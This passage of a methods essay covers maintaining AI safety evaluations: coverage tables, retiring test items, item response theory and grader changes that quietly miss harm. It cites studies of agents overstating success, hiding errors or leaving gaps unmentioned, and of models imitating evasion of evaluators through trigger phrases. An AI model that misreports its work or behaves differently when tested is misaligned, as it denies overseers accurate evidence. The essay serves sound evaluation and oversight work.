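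Writing the rows before looking at the items is important because a table built from existing items has no empty rows, so it can't reveal a gap. Rows can come from laws, threat models or studies of real use. Yang and colleagues, for instance, divide false reports into misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. They classified 339 claims, all of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success made up 69% of them. Types that users rarely notice are probably more common than these data suggest, so a low count is a poor reason to leave out a row.

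For the invented evaluation, the table might look like this:

| Condition in which an agent hides an error | Items | Number | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | H01–H24 | 24 | 90% |
| Task of more than an hour | H25–H37 | 13 | 71% |
| User mentions a deadline | H38–H39 | 2 | 17% |
| Agent can alter the log that shows the error | H40 | 1 | 9% |
| A subagent made the error | none | 0 | 0% |

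The last column applies the earlier detection formula to independent items. It assumes that the agent always makes the planted error and hides it 10% of the time, and that the grader catches 90% of cases.

H40 is the slow database task that the maintainer deleted. If an agent hides errors equally often in all conditions, deleting H40 lowers the chance that the evaluation flags it at least once from 97.7% to 97.5%. But if an agent hides errors only when it can alter a log, the evaluation no longer detects it. The table also shows that coverage of this condition was already weak before the deletion. NASA advises projects to link each safety-critical requirement to several tests, and by that standard the last three rows all need more tasks.

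Such tables can be very large. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the six benchmarks did not include dedicated tests of dangerous abilities, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The method still works well, because the questions alone would never have revealed which topics were missing. AIR 2024, which introduces a benchmark based on regulation, makes a similar comparison. According to Yu and colleagues, the best of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of the new benchmark's detailed risk categories.

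A table can have no empty cells and still have few test items in each. OpenAI's suite has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per clause. Under the assumptions used above, three items give a 25% chance of detection. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge this limitation, calling the suite a low-resolution view of adherence. OpenAI uses denser tests for specific problems.

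### Three proposed edits

Suppose a maintainer worries that the 24 short tasks have leaked into training data and wants to change the company names, table names and figures in them. The agent would still cause the error and see it in the output, the prompt would still not mention honesty, and the grader would still have all the necessary information. This edit is safe if a quick check shows that agents still make the planted error in at least half of runs, since a new table name could accidentally give the trap away.

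Another maintainer, tired of disputes over reports that merely leave something out, proposes that the grader flag only false statements. The definition of a positive result includes omissions, so after this edit the test would no longer cover part of the risk, even though the grading seems more precise.

Smyth and colleagues found that when Grok-4.6 had not opened every file, it falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of runs and left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and never simply left the gap out. If only false claims counted, Grok-4.6's rate of misleading reports would fall from about 76% to 10% while Opus 5's stayed at 59%, so Grok-4.6 would appear far more honest even though it misled users more often.

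The hardest proposal is to let the agent delegate work to subagents. This would make the test more realistic, since Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs when Smyth and colleagues left the choice to the agent. But the record was written for an agent that works alone. If a subagent deletes valid accounts and reports success, the main agent may repeat the false report without seeing the error. That is not a violation under the record's definition of a positive result, which requires the error to appear in output the main agent received, but the path to harm looks much the same as in a violation, because the user accepts damaged work.

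The record doesn't show whether careless repetition belongs to the risk. Running the same models with and without subagents would show how the results change, but it wouldn't answer that question. The owner has to decide and write down the answer. Until then, it is sensible to add separate items with subagents and leave the 40 existing ones unchanged.

### Objections to keeping records

Records take time to write and maintain. NASA says managing the links can be labour-intensive and recommends assigning the work to a specific person. If each record takes half a day, a suite of 30 evaluations takes one person about three weeks. That is a small amount of time for a suite that informs release decisions, but reconstructing the purpose of an old test may take much longer if its author has left. For small projects, NASA accepts spreadsheets and suggests tracing the most important requirements first.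 With this shortcut, somebody may rank a critical requirement too low. Yu and colleagues rate documenting excluded risks and deployment assumptions as low-effort work.

Records can also become outdated, which may be worse than having none because people trust them. NASA's *SWE-071* requires managers to update test plans and procedures so that they stay consistent with the requirements. A suite's maintainers can do something similar by storing the record beside the items and reviewing both in the same edit. This does not help when the models change but nobody edits the suite. If a more careful model makes the planted error in only half of runs, the chance of detection on the short tasks falls from 90% to 67%. A script can count how often the error occurs and alert the owner when an assumption fails.

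False confidence from complete documentation is harder to prevent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, warns that developers may present such documentation as proof of a rigorous test. Even a full table can be useless. During NASA's Orbital Space Plane project, contractors delivered traceability tables that did not explain why the requirements existed, and reviewers could not understand the work. If the documentation must include a path to harm and a definition of a positive result, reviewers can spot empty paperwork more easily by comparing both with real transcripts.

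Records also cannot reveal a risk that nobody has thought of, because the table only shows when an existing row has no items. This is a serious limit, since many benchmarks test only predefined risks. Better documentation will not remove it, so teams still need open-ended testing to find new risks. The record has the narrower use of making it harder to accidentally delete the only test for a risk the team has already identified.

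## Removing, replacing and retiring test items

A coverage table shows what a suite would lose if a maintainer deleted an item, but not whether there is a good reason to delete it. Maintainers usually delete an item because it is broken, ambiguous, leaked, always passed, redundant or expensive. These are real problems, but deletion is often not the best way to deal with them.

### Reasons for removing an item

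A broken item gives wrong results whatever the model does. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites a review that found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed. Before deleting a broken item, the maintainer should check which way it is wrong. An item that flags harmless behaviour may also catch harmful behaviour, so it is better to repair it. If an item passes every model, perhaps because a tool it needs never starts, deleting it loses no coverage. But nobody was testing the risk while the item was broken, so someone should correct the reports that counted it.

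Ambiguous items have no agreed right answer. OpenAI's reviewers flagged 38.3% of the samples they checked in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, because the task description left out necessary details. Removing such items from a test of ability mostly removes noise, but a safety item may be meant to test how a model handles ambiguity. If a nurse asks what dose of a common drug is lethal, for example, experts may disagree about the right reply. A team that deletes every item like this keeps only the clear cases, which models handle best. The team should first check whether experts disagree because of the wording, which an editor can fix, or because the policy is unclear, which its owner has to settle.

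After a refusal item leaks, a pass is weaker evidence that a model is safe, but a failure still shows a clear problem, because the model helped with the harmful request even though it had probably seen the right reply. The old item can therefore stay in the suite without counting towards the score, while a new one takes its place in the coverage table. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest replacing fixed details with random variables, which works if the item keeps the features listed in its intent record.

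Items that every current model passes can be worth keeping as regression items, because a later failure would be important. For example, SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. According to AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page in a Stanford lab's catalogue of benchmarks, the test has results for 81 models and is saturated. Its requests are still good regression items, because if a new model started to help with them, its developer would want to know immediately. A regression item is only useful if it can still fail, so the team maintaining the suite should run it on a model that is known to misbehave. If that model passes too, the fault may lie in the item, the grader or a filter in front of the model.

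Redundancy is harder to establish. One item makes another redundant if it would catch every problem the other would, but maintainers can only see that two items have similar wording or have given matching results so far. Even near-duplicates improve the chance of detection. In the earlier example of 60 items from six templates, halving the number of items from each template would reduce that chance from 77% to 63%.

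Expensive items are often the only ones that test their conditions. Long agent tasks and trials with experts cost more because they reproduce situations that a single prompt can't. A team that always cuts the most expensive items will keep reducing coverage in the same few rows of its table. Before cutting an item, the team should ask how often it needs the result, since a test that informs release decisions doesn't have to run on every version of a model in training.

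### Item response theory

Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, has a formal way to decide which items are worth asking. Item response theory describes each test-taker by an ability, θ, and each item by two numbers. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The two-parameter formula is

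P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of passing. If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of −1 passes it 12% of the time, one with an ability of 0 passes 50% of the time, and one with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time. On a safety benchmark, passing means giving the response that the benchmark rewards, and "ability" is the general tendency to do so.

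Researchers estimate all these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items. They can then calculate an item's information, which measures how much a response to it narrows down a model's ability:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. For the item above, the information is 1 at an ability of 0 but only about 0.01 at an ability of 3, where the model passes 99.8% of the time. About 100 items this easy provide as much information as one item at the model's own level. Adaptive testing therefore gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate of its ability and then chooses the next item.

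In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They removed unanswered items and items on which all models got the same result, which left 5,067. Few items had unanimous results, partly because the models ranged from very small to very large. All 520 AdvBench prompts remained, so the benchmark's simple text-matching grader must have marked at least one model as failing each of them. A company that tests only its own latest models would probably find far more items that every model passes.

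They then selected items using three-quarters of the models and tested the selection on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, at 97–99% lower cost. The estimates had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92–0.94 with the full ones. The advantage faded in longer tests, and with 50 items, random selection estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

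Items can also look informative by chance. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of the models to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the other half. A statistical correction that reduces extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. The most striking result was on AIR-Bench 2024, where six adaptive items out of 5,694 produced rankings that correlated at 0.91 with those from the full benchmark. The method did badly on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, where more than 3,000 adaptive items did not reach a correlation of 0.90 but about 556 randomly chosen items did.

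### Why recovering a score does not preserve coverage

AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 risk categories. Six items can test at most six of them, so at least 308, or 98%, go untested.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the requests in one category and to none in the others. With about 18 items per category and a grader that catches 90% of harmful answers, the full benchmark has about an 82% chance of flagging the problem. The six-item test has about a 9% chance if it includes an item from that category, and no chance otherwise. The problem lowers the full score by only 0.03 percentage points, so the short test can miss it completely and still estimate that score very accurately. A test that recovers the score may therefore have lost nearly all of the benchmark's coverage.

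Choosing items by information can reduce coverage more than choosing them at random. Both studies select items for a benchmark by fitting a single ability to it. If models fail an item for reasons unrelated to that ability, the item gets a low discrimination estimate and tends to be left out. Such an item is mostly noise for ranking models, but in a safety suite it may be the only evidence of a separate risk. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to hidden instructions.

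Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found direct evidence of several abilities. One ability explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. It was unclear from the data whether there are two abilities or three. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The researchers also note that a short test inherits the limits of the full benchmark, which may not predict safety in real use, and that the short test's items may not stay informative for future models.

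Their study also gives a reason to keep easy items. To imitate a model that hides bad behaviour from evaluators, they used system prompts to make models extremely cautious in part of a test, either in their weakest category or when a trigger phrase appeared. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its overall score looks normal. A check for such patterns flagged 90% of the runs with caution in the weakest category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but also 10% of ordinary models. It worked about as well with 100 items as with 196. A ten-item adaptive test would probably provide too little data for the check, because it concentrates on items near the model's level. A model trained to hide its behaviour might also be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

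The best argument for short tests is that they free money for testing other risks, as Spagliardi and colleagues point out. This can be worthwhile if the team plans it row by row. For example, taking the three most informative items from each AIR-Bench category would require 942 items and still save 83% of the cost. But in the example above, the chance of flagging the problem would fall from 82% to about 25%. Short tests work well for comparing versions of a model during training, when a team mainly wants to notice large changes, but they are poor evidence that a model is free of a particular problem.

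### What happened when software engineers shrank their tests

Software engineers have studied a more careful way to remove tests since the 1990s. Their tools remove a test only if the remaining tests still run all the same parts of the program. The equivalent for a safety suite is to remove an item only if doing so doesn't empty any row of the suite's coverage table.

In *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Wong, Horgan and colleagues (1995) measured how shrinking a test suite affects its ability to find faults. They planted faults in ten common Unix programs and generated random test suites. The suites that ran 90–95% of the code blocks shrank by 44% on average and found only 1.45% fewer faults. Gregg Rothermel and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on seven sets of C programs and found much larger losses. More than half of their 1,000 suites lost over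 50% of their fault detection, and some lost all of it.

One difference was that all of Rothermel's faults were hard to find, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the tests detected them, while only 41% of Wong's were. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wong's reduced suites also detected nearly all the hard faults. But Wong's suites included a few tests that caught most or all of the faults, so removing tests was unlikely to lose much fault detection. Rothermel's contained many tests that ran no additional code but evidently still found faults.

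Both groups also studied a larger program, written for the European Space Agency. Wong's average loss on it was below 7.3% and Rothermel's was 8.9%. Since their results nearly agree on the same program, the disagreement elsewhere probably comes from differences in the programs, tests and faults rather than in how the groups cut their suites. Random cuts of the same size lost 18.1% in Rothermel's experiment, so choosing tests carefully about halved the loss.

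Later experiments also had conflicting results. In *Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests*, Heimdahl and George planted 100 faults in a model of an aircraft's flight guidance system and found that reduced suites detected significantly fewer of them. In *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction*, Zhang, Marinov and colleagues tested 19 versions of four Java programs, using suites the programs' developers had written, and found no substantial loss in fault detection.

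The most useful evidence for maintainers comes from real failures. In *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) examined 1,478 failed builds (automatic test runs after a code change) from 32 open-source projects. They went back to earlier versions that passed all their tests, cut each suite to about half its size and checked which later failures the smaller suite would have caught. At the time of the cut, the smaller suites missed only 2.7% of artificial faults. But 21% to 26% of the later failed builds would have passed, depending on the reduction algorithm, because the cut had removed every test that failed. These figures exclude builds in which only newly written tests failed.

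In one project, Shi and colleagues cut the suite from 753 tests to 334 and removed the only test that failed in a later build. On average, only about 20% of the tests in a suite later failed, so with hindsight the developers could have removed the rest. But neither the size of a cut nor the share of artificial faults it missed was a good predictor of what it would miss later. Every removed test was passing at the time, so nobody could have identified the important ones from test results.

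The comparison between software and AI models is imperfect. A fault in a program may affect a single function, while a model that becomes more willing to help with one harmful request may also help with many similar ones. This makes individual safety items easier to replace. But a new model can differ from the last one far more than successive builds of a program do, so past results may be an even worse guide than they are for software.

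### Retiring a whole evaluation

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for retiring a benchmark, intended as flexible guidance without fixed thresholds. Three of them, saturation, leakage and frequent labelling errors, are problems that also affect individual items. A benchmark may also be so unbalanced that a model does well by always giving the most common answer. Its task may no longer matter, or its assumptions may no longer hold, for example when a test asks a model to find one fact in a long text but real applications require it to combine several. Finally, the meaning of its labels may have changed along with language and social norms.

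Whether a saturated safety test can be retired depends on what it measures. If every new model passes a test of a dangerous ability, the developer can retire the test and assume from then on that its models have the ability. Retiring it does little harm as long as the safeguards reflect that assumption. A saturated test of refusals should stay in the suite to catch regressions in later models.

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, in which the developer fixes or removes the faulty parts and keeps the rest. Partial retirement is often enough for leakage or imbalance, while an obsolete task or a false assumption usually requires full retirement. Either way, they want a public report that gives the affected version, the reasons and evidence, a timetable, any alternatives, and instructions for interpreting old results. Government agencies or industry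 panels could also retire a benchmark whose developers have abandoned it, and the developers could appeal.

Some argue that companies have little incentive to retire benchmarks on which their models look good. With safety tests, companies also have an incentive to retire the ones on which their models look bad. The removal conditions in the intent record and an independent reviewer help guard against both incentives. The retirement report for a safety suite should also list the rows of the coverage table that will become weaker or empty, and name the person who accepted the loss of coverage.

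### When a new test subsumes an old one

A new test subsumes an old one if it would probably flag every model that the old one would flag. Teams often rely on the claim that the new test subsumes the old one when they replace a test, as Anthropic did with its influence-operations suite. San Joaquin and colleagues ask for alternatives but don't ask for proof that they detect the same problems.

Matching topics and correlated scores are not enough to show that one test can replace another. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so either benchmark predicts about 79% of the variation in the other. Some of the remaining 21% could come from a model's unusual weakness.

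The comparison should start with the coverage table. For every row that the old test covers, the new test needs items that keep the essential features in the intent record. The detection-probability formula should also give each row at least as high a chance of detection as before. The team should then run both tests, with the same grader, on models that fail the old one, such as older models or versions without refusal training. If the team uses only current models and they pass both tests, the comparison provides no evidence that the new test detects the failures the old one did, however many models it includes.

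When the new test misses a failure that the old test found, the team needs to explain why. The old test may have been wrong about that model, or the new one may have a gap. Even if the new test catches all ten of the old test's known failures, it could still miss up to 26% of such failures, at 95% confidence. With 30 known failures the limit is about 10%, and with 59 it is 5%. These figures assume that the known failures are independent and resemble future ones. A team that can't find enough known failures can keep running a few old items alongside the new test.

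### Choosing what to do with an item

The decision to remove, replace or retire an item depends on whether it can still detect the problem and how much the suite needs it. The owner therefore has to set a minimum chance of detection for each row of the coverage table.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The item works, and without it the row would fall below the required chance of detection. | Confirm that a model known to misbehave fails it. |
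| Run less often | The item works and the row needs it, but it is expensive or current models always pass it. | Set the longest acceptable delay, and run it before every release. |
| Replace | The row needs the item, but it is broken, leaked or badly worded. | Show that the new item catches the old one's known failures. |
| Retire | The row meets the requirement without the item, or the owner has decided that the risk no longer needs a test. | Record the reason, and archive the item with its grader and environment. |

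Running items less often reduces coverage much less than deleting them. Suppose that each week the team runs a different 15 of the 60 items that together had a 94% chance of detecting a harmful tendency. The chance of detection is 50% in any one week but returns to 94% over four weeks if the tendency persists. If the team permanently cut the 60 items to 15, repeating the same prompts would raise the chance of detection much less.

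To apply the procedure to the invented evaluation of agents that hide their errors, suppose its owner wants at least an 80% chance of detection in every row. The row for short tasks has 24 items and needs only 18, so the team can retire six. H40, the slow database task, is the only item in its row, so the team should fix its crashes and run it before each release instead of every week. The team would also have to write 17 more tasks like it to reach 80%.

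## Changing graders and pass thresholds

Some of the edits reported in Anthropic's system cards changed a grader. Such a change can stop a suite from flagging a risk even if it keeps every test item. A new grader can miss far more harm than the old one and still score better on most of the metrics teams usually report.

### Edits that change a grader

A team may reword the rubric (the written grading instructions), or keep the rubric and replace the judge (the language model that applies it) with a newer or cheaper model.

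Moving a threshold can change what counts as harmful without any rewording. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, had people rate responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. A response rated 3 gives some relevant information with significant caveats. If a maintainer raised the threshold to 4, all such responses would pass.

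The rule for scoring unclear cases has a similar effect. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on 35,508 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. One judge, Qwen3Guard, can label a response "disputed" instead of safe or unsafe. It caught 60.17% of the unsafe responses when "disputed" counted as unsafe, but only 45.40% when it counted as safe. The second rule missed about 1,040 more unsafe responses, yet accuracy rose from 80.06% to 83.59%. The exact figures are uncertain because other models supplied most of the reference labels and experts checked only samples. But whatever the labels, counting fewer responses as unsafe can never increase the share of unsafe responses caught.

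Teams also change how they combine several runs of an item. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of attempts and the team runs the item five times. If one harmful attempt is enough to fail the item, the model fails 67% of the time. If three are required, it fails 6% of the time. The stricter rule also produces more false alarms. Under that rule, a grader that wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses would fail a harmless model on 14% of items.

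The metric usually keeps its name through these edits. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that metrics with the same name can use different judges, success criteria and aggregation rules. Some benchmarks use "attack success rate" for the raw share of successful jailbreaks, while others count each strategy only once or grade the severity of the response. A "safety score" may mean that the model leaked nothing it was told to withhold, or it may be a weighted average of medical safety ratings. Solanke gives examples without a full count, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Solanke recommends a public register of each metric's exact definition, judge and aggregation rule, which would also make a change of grader visible.

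### The observed harmful rate

Let p be the true harmful rate, the share of responses that are really harmful. Se is the grader's sensitivity, written s in the earlier detection formula. Sp is its specificity, the share of harmless responses it correctly leaves unflagged. On average, the grader reports a harmful rate of

p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Here p × Se is the share of responses that the grader correctly flags as harmful, and (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) is the share that it flags wrongly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the share of answers that a judge marks as correct.

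Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 4% are harmful, and a team replaces a grader that produces too many false alarms:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| Harmful responses flagged, out of 400 | 380 | 280 |
| Harmful responses missed | 20 (5%) | 120 (30%) |
| Harmless responses flagged, out of 9,600 | 288 | 48 |
| Reported harmful rate | 6.7% | 3.3% |
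| Agreement with human labels | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 85% |

The new grader misses six times as many harmful responses as the old one, yet it scores better on other measures. It agrees with people more often, a larger share of its flags are correct, and the harmful rate it reports is closer to the true 4%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, rises from 0.71 to 0.77. These measures can improve because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1, so a gain of 2.5 points in specificity removes 240 errors, while a loss of 25 points in sensitivity adds only 100.

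Real judges differ in the same way. In a test by Yang, Huang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard had almost identical accuracy (82.07% and 82.09%), but Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of unsafe responses and WildGuard caught only 23%. A grader that never flagged anything would have been 79.9% accurate.

Changing the grader also changes what a pass threshold means. Suppose the team releases a model only if its reported harmful rate is below 5%. Under the old grader, that limit corresponds to a true rate of 2.2%. Under the new one, it corresponds to 6.5%, so the team tolerates almost three times as much harm without having changed the limit. To keep the old standard, it would have to lower the limit to about 2.0%.

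The formula can also run backwards. If the team knows Se and Sp, it can estimate the true rate as

p = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Both graders then give 4%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, together with a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimates of Se and Sp. These errors can change the corrected rate substantially when harm is rare. For example, if the new grader flags none of 100 responses that people labeled harmless, the corrected rate is 4.7%, but if it flags one, the rate is 3.3%. The correction estimates how many harmful responses the grader missed but does not identify them, so it cannot reveal a new kind of harm.

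An average sensitivity can hide a much larger loss on one risk. Suppose 300 of the 400 harmful responses are open compliance and 100 are partial compliance behind a disclaimer. The new grader's 70% sensitivity could come from catching 270 of the 300 but only 10 of the 100. If 20 independent items test for partial compliance and the model partially complies 10% of the time, the chance of at least one correct flag falls from 86% with the old grader to 18% with the new one.

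A report of a grader change has to give the sensitivity and specificity of both graders. It has to break sensitivity down by risk and state how many labelled responses each figure is based on. It should also give the harmful rate under each grader on the same set of responses, and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. The report can include agreement with human labels as well, but not in place of these figures.

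### Why graders become laxer

People mostly read the responses that a grader flags, so most of the errors that lead them to edit the grader are false alarms. With the old grader in the example, a reviewer finds one false alarm in every two or three flagged responses, but would have to read about 470 unflagged responses to find one harmful response that the grader missed. The natural fix for a false alarm is to add an exception, such as "do not flag historical discussion" or "do not flag answers with a safety warning". Each exception removes the false alarms that prompted it, but may also stop the grader from flagging harmful responses that nobody has read.

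Researchers face the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 6,642 human labels on responses that a judge had already flagged. The researchers did not label unflagged responses because almost all would have been harmless and labeling them would have been too expensive. People rated 5,205 of the flagged responses as harmless, so complaints that judges flag too much can be justified. But this design could not measure how much harm the judge had missed, and a team that tuned its grader on such data would find only reasons to make it less strict.

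Grading standards can also change while people grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. Participants in their study refined their criteria in response to the outputs they graded, so the criteria depended partly on which outputs they saw. The researchers compared this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they notice common errors, and suggested regrading earlier outputs after a change.

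A later paper, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also reports that people added and refined criteria, often about formatting and readability, after seeing outputs. It leaves open whether they had come to understand the task better or were only reacting to those particular outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats drift as useful and presents a tool that derives scoring rules from graded outputs, since people often cannot state all their criteria in advance.

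Reading real responses may expose a gap in a safety grader's definition of harm. But if a reviewer reads only flagged responses, most of the surprises will be responses that turn out to be harmless, and the criteria will tend to become more lenient. Anyone who changes a criterion should therefore test the new version on a mixed set of old responses, including known harmful ones, before adding it to the rubric.

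### How far scores move when only the grader changes

Rewording a judge's prompt can substantially change a model's measured harmful rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Asking the judge to check each claim separately or to act as an expert had little effect, but rates varied by up to 20.1 percentage points between prompts that differed only in phrasing.

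Much of the variation came from copyright, which makes up a quarter of the requests. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright and by no more than 5.4 for any other category. That makes the result less alarming for severe harms, although the rate for chemical and biological requests still varied by 4.3 points around an average of only 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which wording was best.

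Zhang also tried different judge models. The harm rate was higher with GLM-5 (14.2%) than with Sonnet (7.9%), but GLM-5 was run only with the wordings that made Sonnet strictest. Sonnet's rates with those wordings average about 17%, so the wording probably explains the gap, and GLM-5 may even have been the laxer judge. A team that changes the judge and the rubric in one edit will have the same trouble telling which change affected the results.

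Rewriting a rubric may also change a judge's verdicts too little, so a maintainer can't assume that the judge will apply a new rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases in one condition and 32.2% in the other. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check.

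Judges disagree most about compliance with harmful requests, which matters most for safety. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judges to grade over seven million responses from 21 models. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of how often it complied with harmful ones correlated at only 0.356. On a hate-speech benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful rate of 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The judges disagreed mainly about partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that began with a safety warning.

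One of the researchers also read 50 supposed disagreements and sided with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. The researcher must have sided with both judges in at least 38 cases, so the judges did not disagree there about the label being checked. The figures are therefore poor evidence about which judge was better.

Two judges can also flag nearly the same number of responses but disagree about which ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had a second judge regrade 250 stored responses. One judge flagged 21 as unsafe and the other 19, and the two agreed on 95.2% of the responses. The paper reasonably concludes that its overall rates did not depend on the choice of judge. But these numbers imply that the judges had only 14 flagged responses in common. If a team switched from the judge with 21 flags to the one with 19, the total would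 fall by two, but seven of the original flags would disappear.

### New versions of a judge

A newer judge can be more lenient than the version it replaces, although teams often assume it will be better or stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma was stricter on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but on a broader sample the difference was much smaller and possibly due to chance.

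The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from bad ones, so a reader of the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version worked normally on code reviews, so a judge that passes a check in one domain can fail in another.

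Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each kind of change. If a new judge is uniformly stricter or laxer, a team can adjust the scale. If it ranks responses differently, rescaling can't restore the old order, so the team must regrade everything or keep the old judge. If it gives nearly every response the same score, the team shouldn't use it. They propose an audit of about 200 gradings to tell these cases apart.

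Studies outside safety have also found that upgrading a judge does not reliably improve it. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), newer versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama were not consistently better at judging search results than older ones given the same prompt. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a robust gain at only one step in a series of increasingly large Qwen3 judges, and none between successive MiniMax releases. The evidence, again from outside safety, is more favourable for judges that a team trains itself. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), judges retrained on newer responses graded those responses much better and lost little accuracy on older ones.

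A hosted judge, which runs on another company's servers, can change without any action by the team. A drop in scores may then come from a change in the tested model or in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by having the current judge regularly regrade some responses from a fixed set that people have already labelled. The tested model cannot affect these responses, so if their grades change, the judge has changed.

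In Li's experiments, a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash triggered the judge alarm in all 60 runs. The method keeps a running total of evidence, which a team can check after every new grade without causing extra false alarms. An ordinary significance test, repeated at every step, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li tested general quality scores, not safety verdicts, so a safety team would need to add labelled examples of each important risk.

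Teams should also record which version of the judge graded each response. *REACT* (2026), which presents a method for controlling how models reason, requested a dated version of its judge and confirmed that every completed score came from that version. For some experiments, it also counted how often a fallback judge took over. But it did not store the judge's raw output, so nobody can check why the judge gave a particular verdict.

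If the provider withdraws a judge, the team can no longer run it on new responses. The team can then compare a new judge with the old one only on stored responses that the old judge already graded, and a team that saved only the scores has no responses to regrade. The team should therefore run the old judge on the full labelled set before the withdrawal date. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because the team can archive the model.

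### Checking a new grader

The check starts with a fixed set of labelled responses that includes many rare and borderline harms. A random sample is a poor choice because it contains too few harmful responses, only about 20 in 500 if the true harmful rate is 4%. If the new grader catches 14 of those 20, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If it catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60–79%.

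Harmful examples can come from older models, models without refusal training and real incidents, or people can write them. Some should be responses that the old grader passed. If the old grader had flagged all of them, it would automatically score 100% on them, and the team would learn nothing about harms that both graders miss. At least two people should label each response using the definition in the intent record, without seeing either grader's verdict. The team can later reuse these responses as seeded cases when it audits the whole suite.

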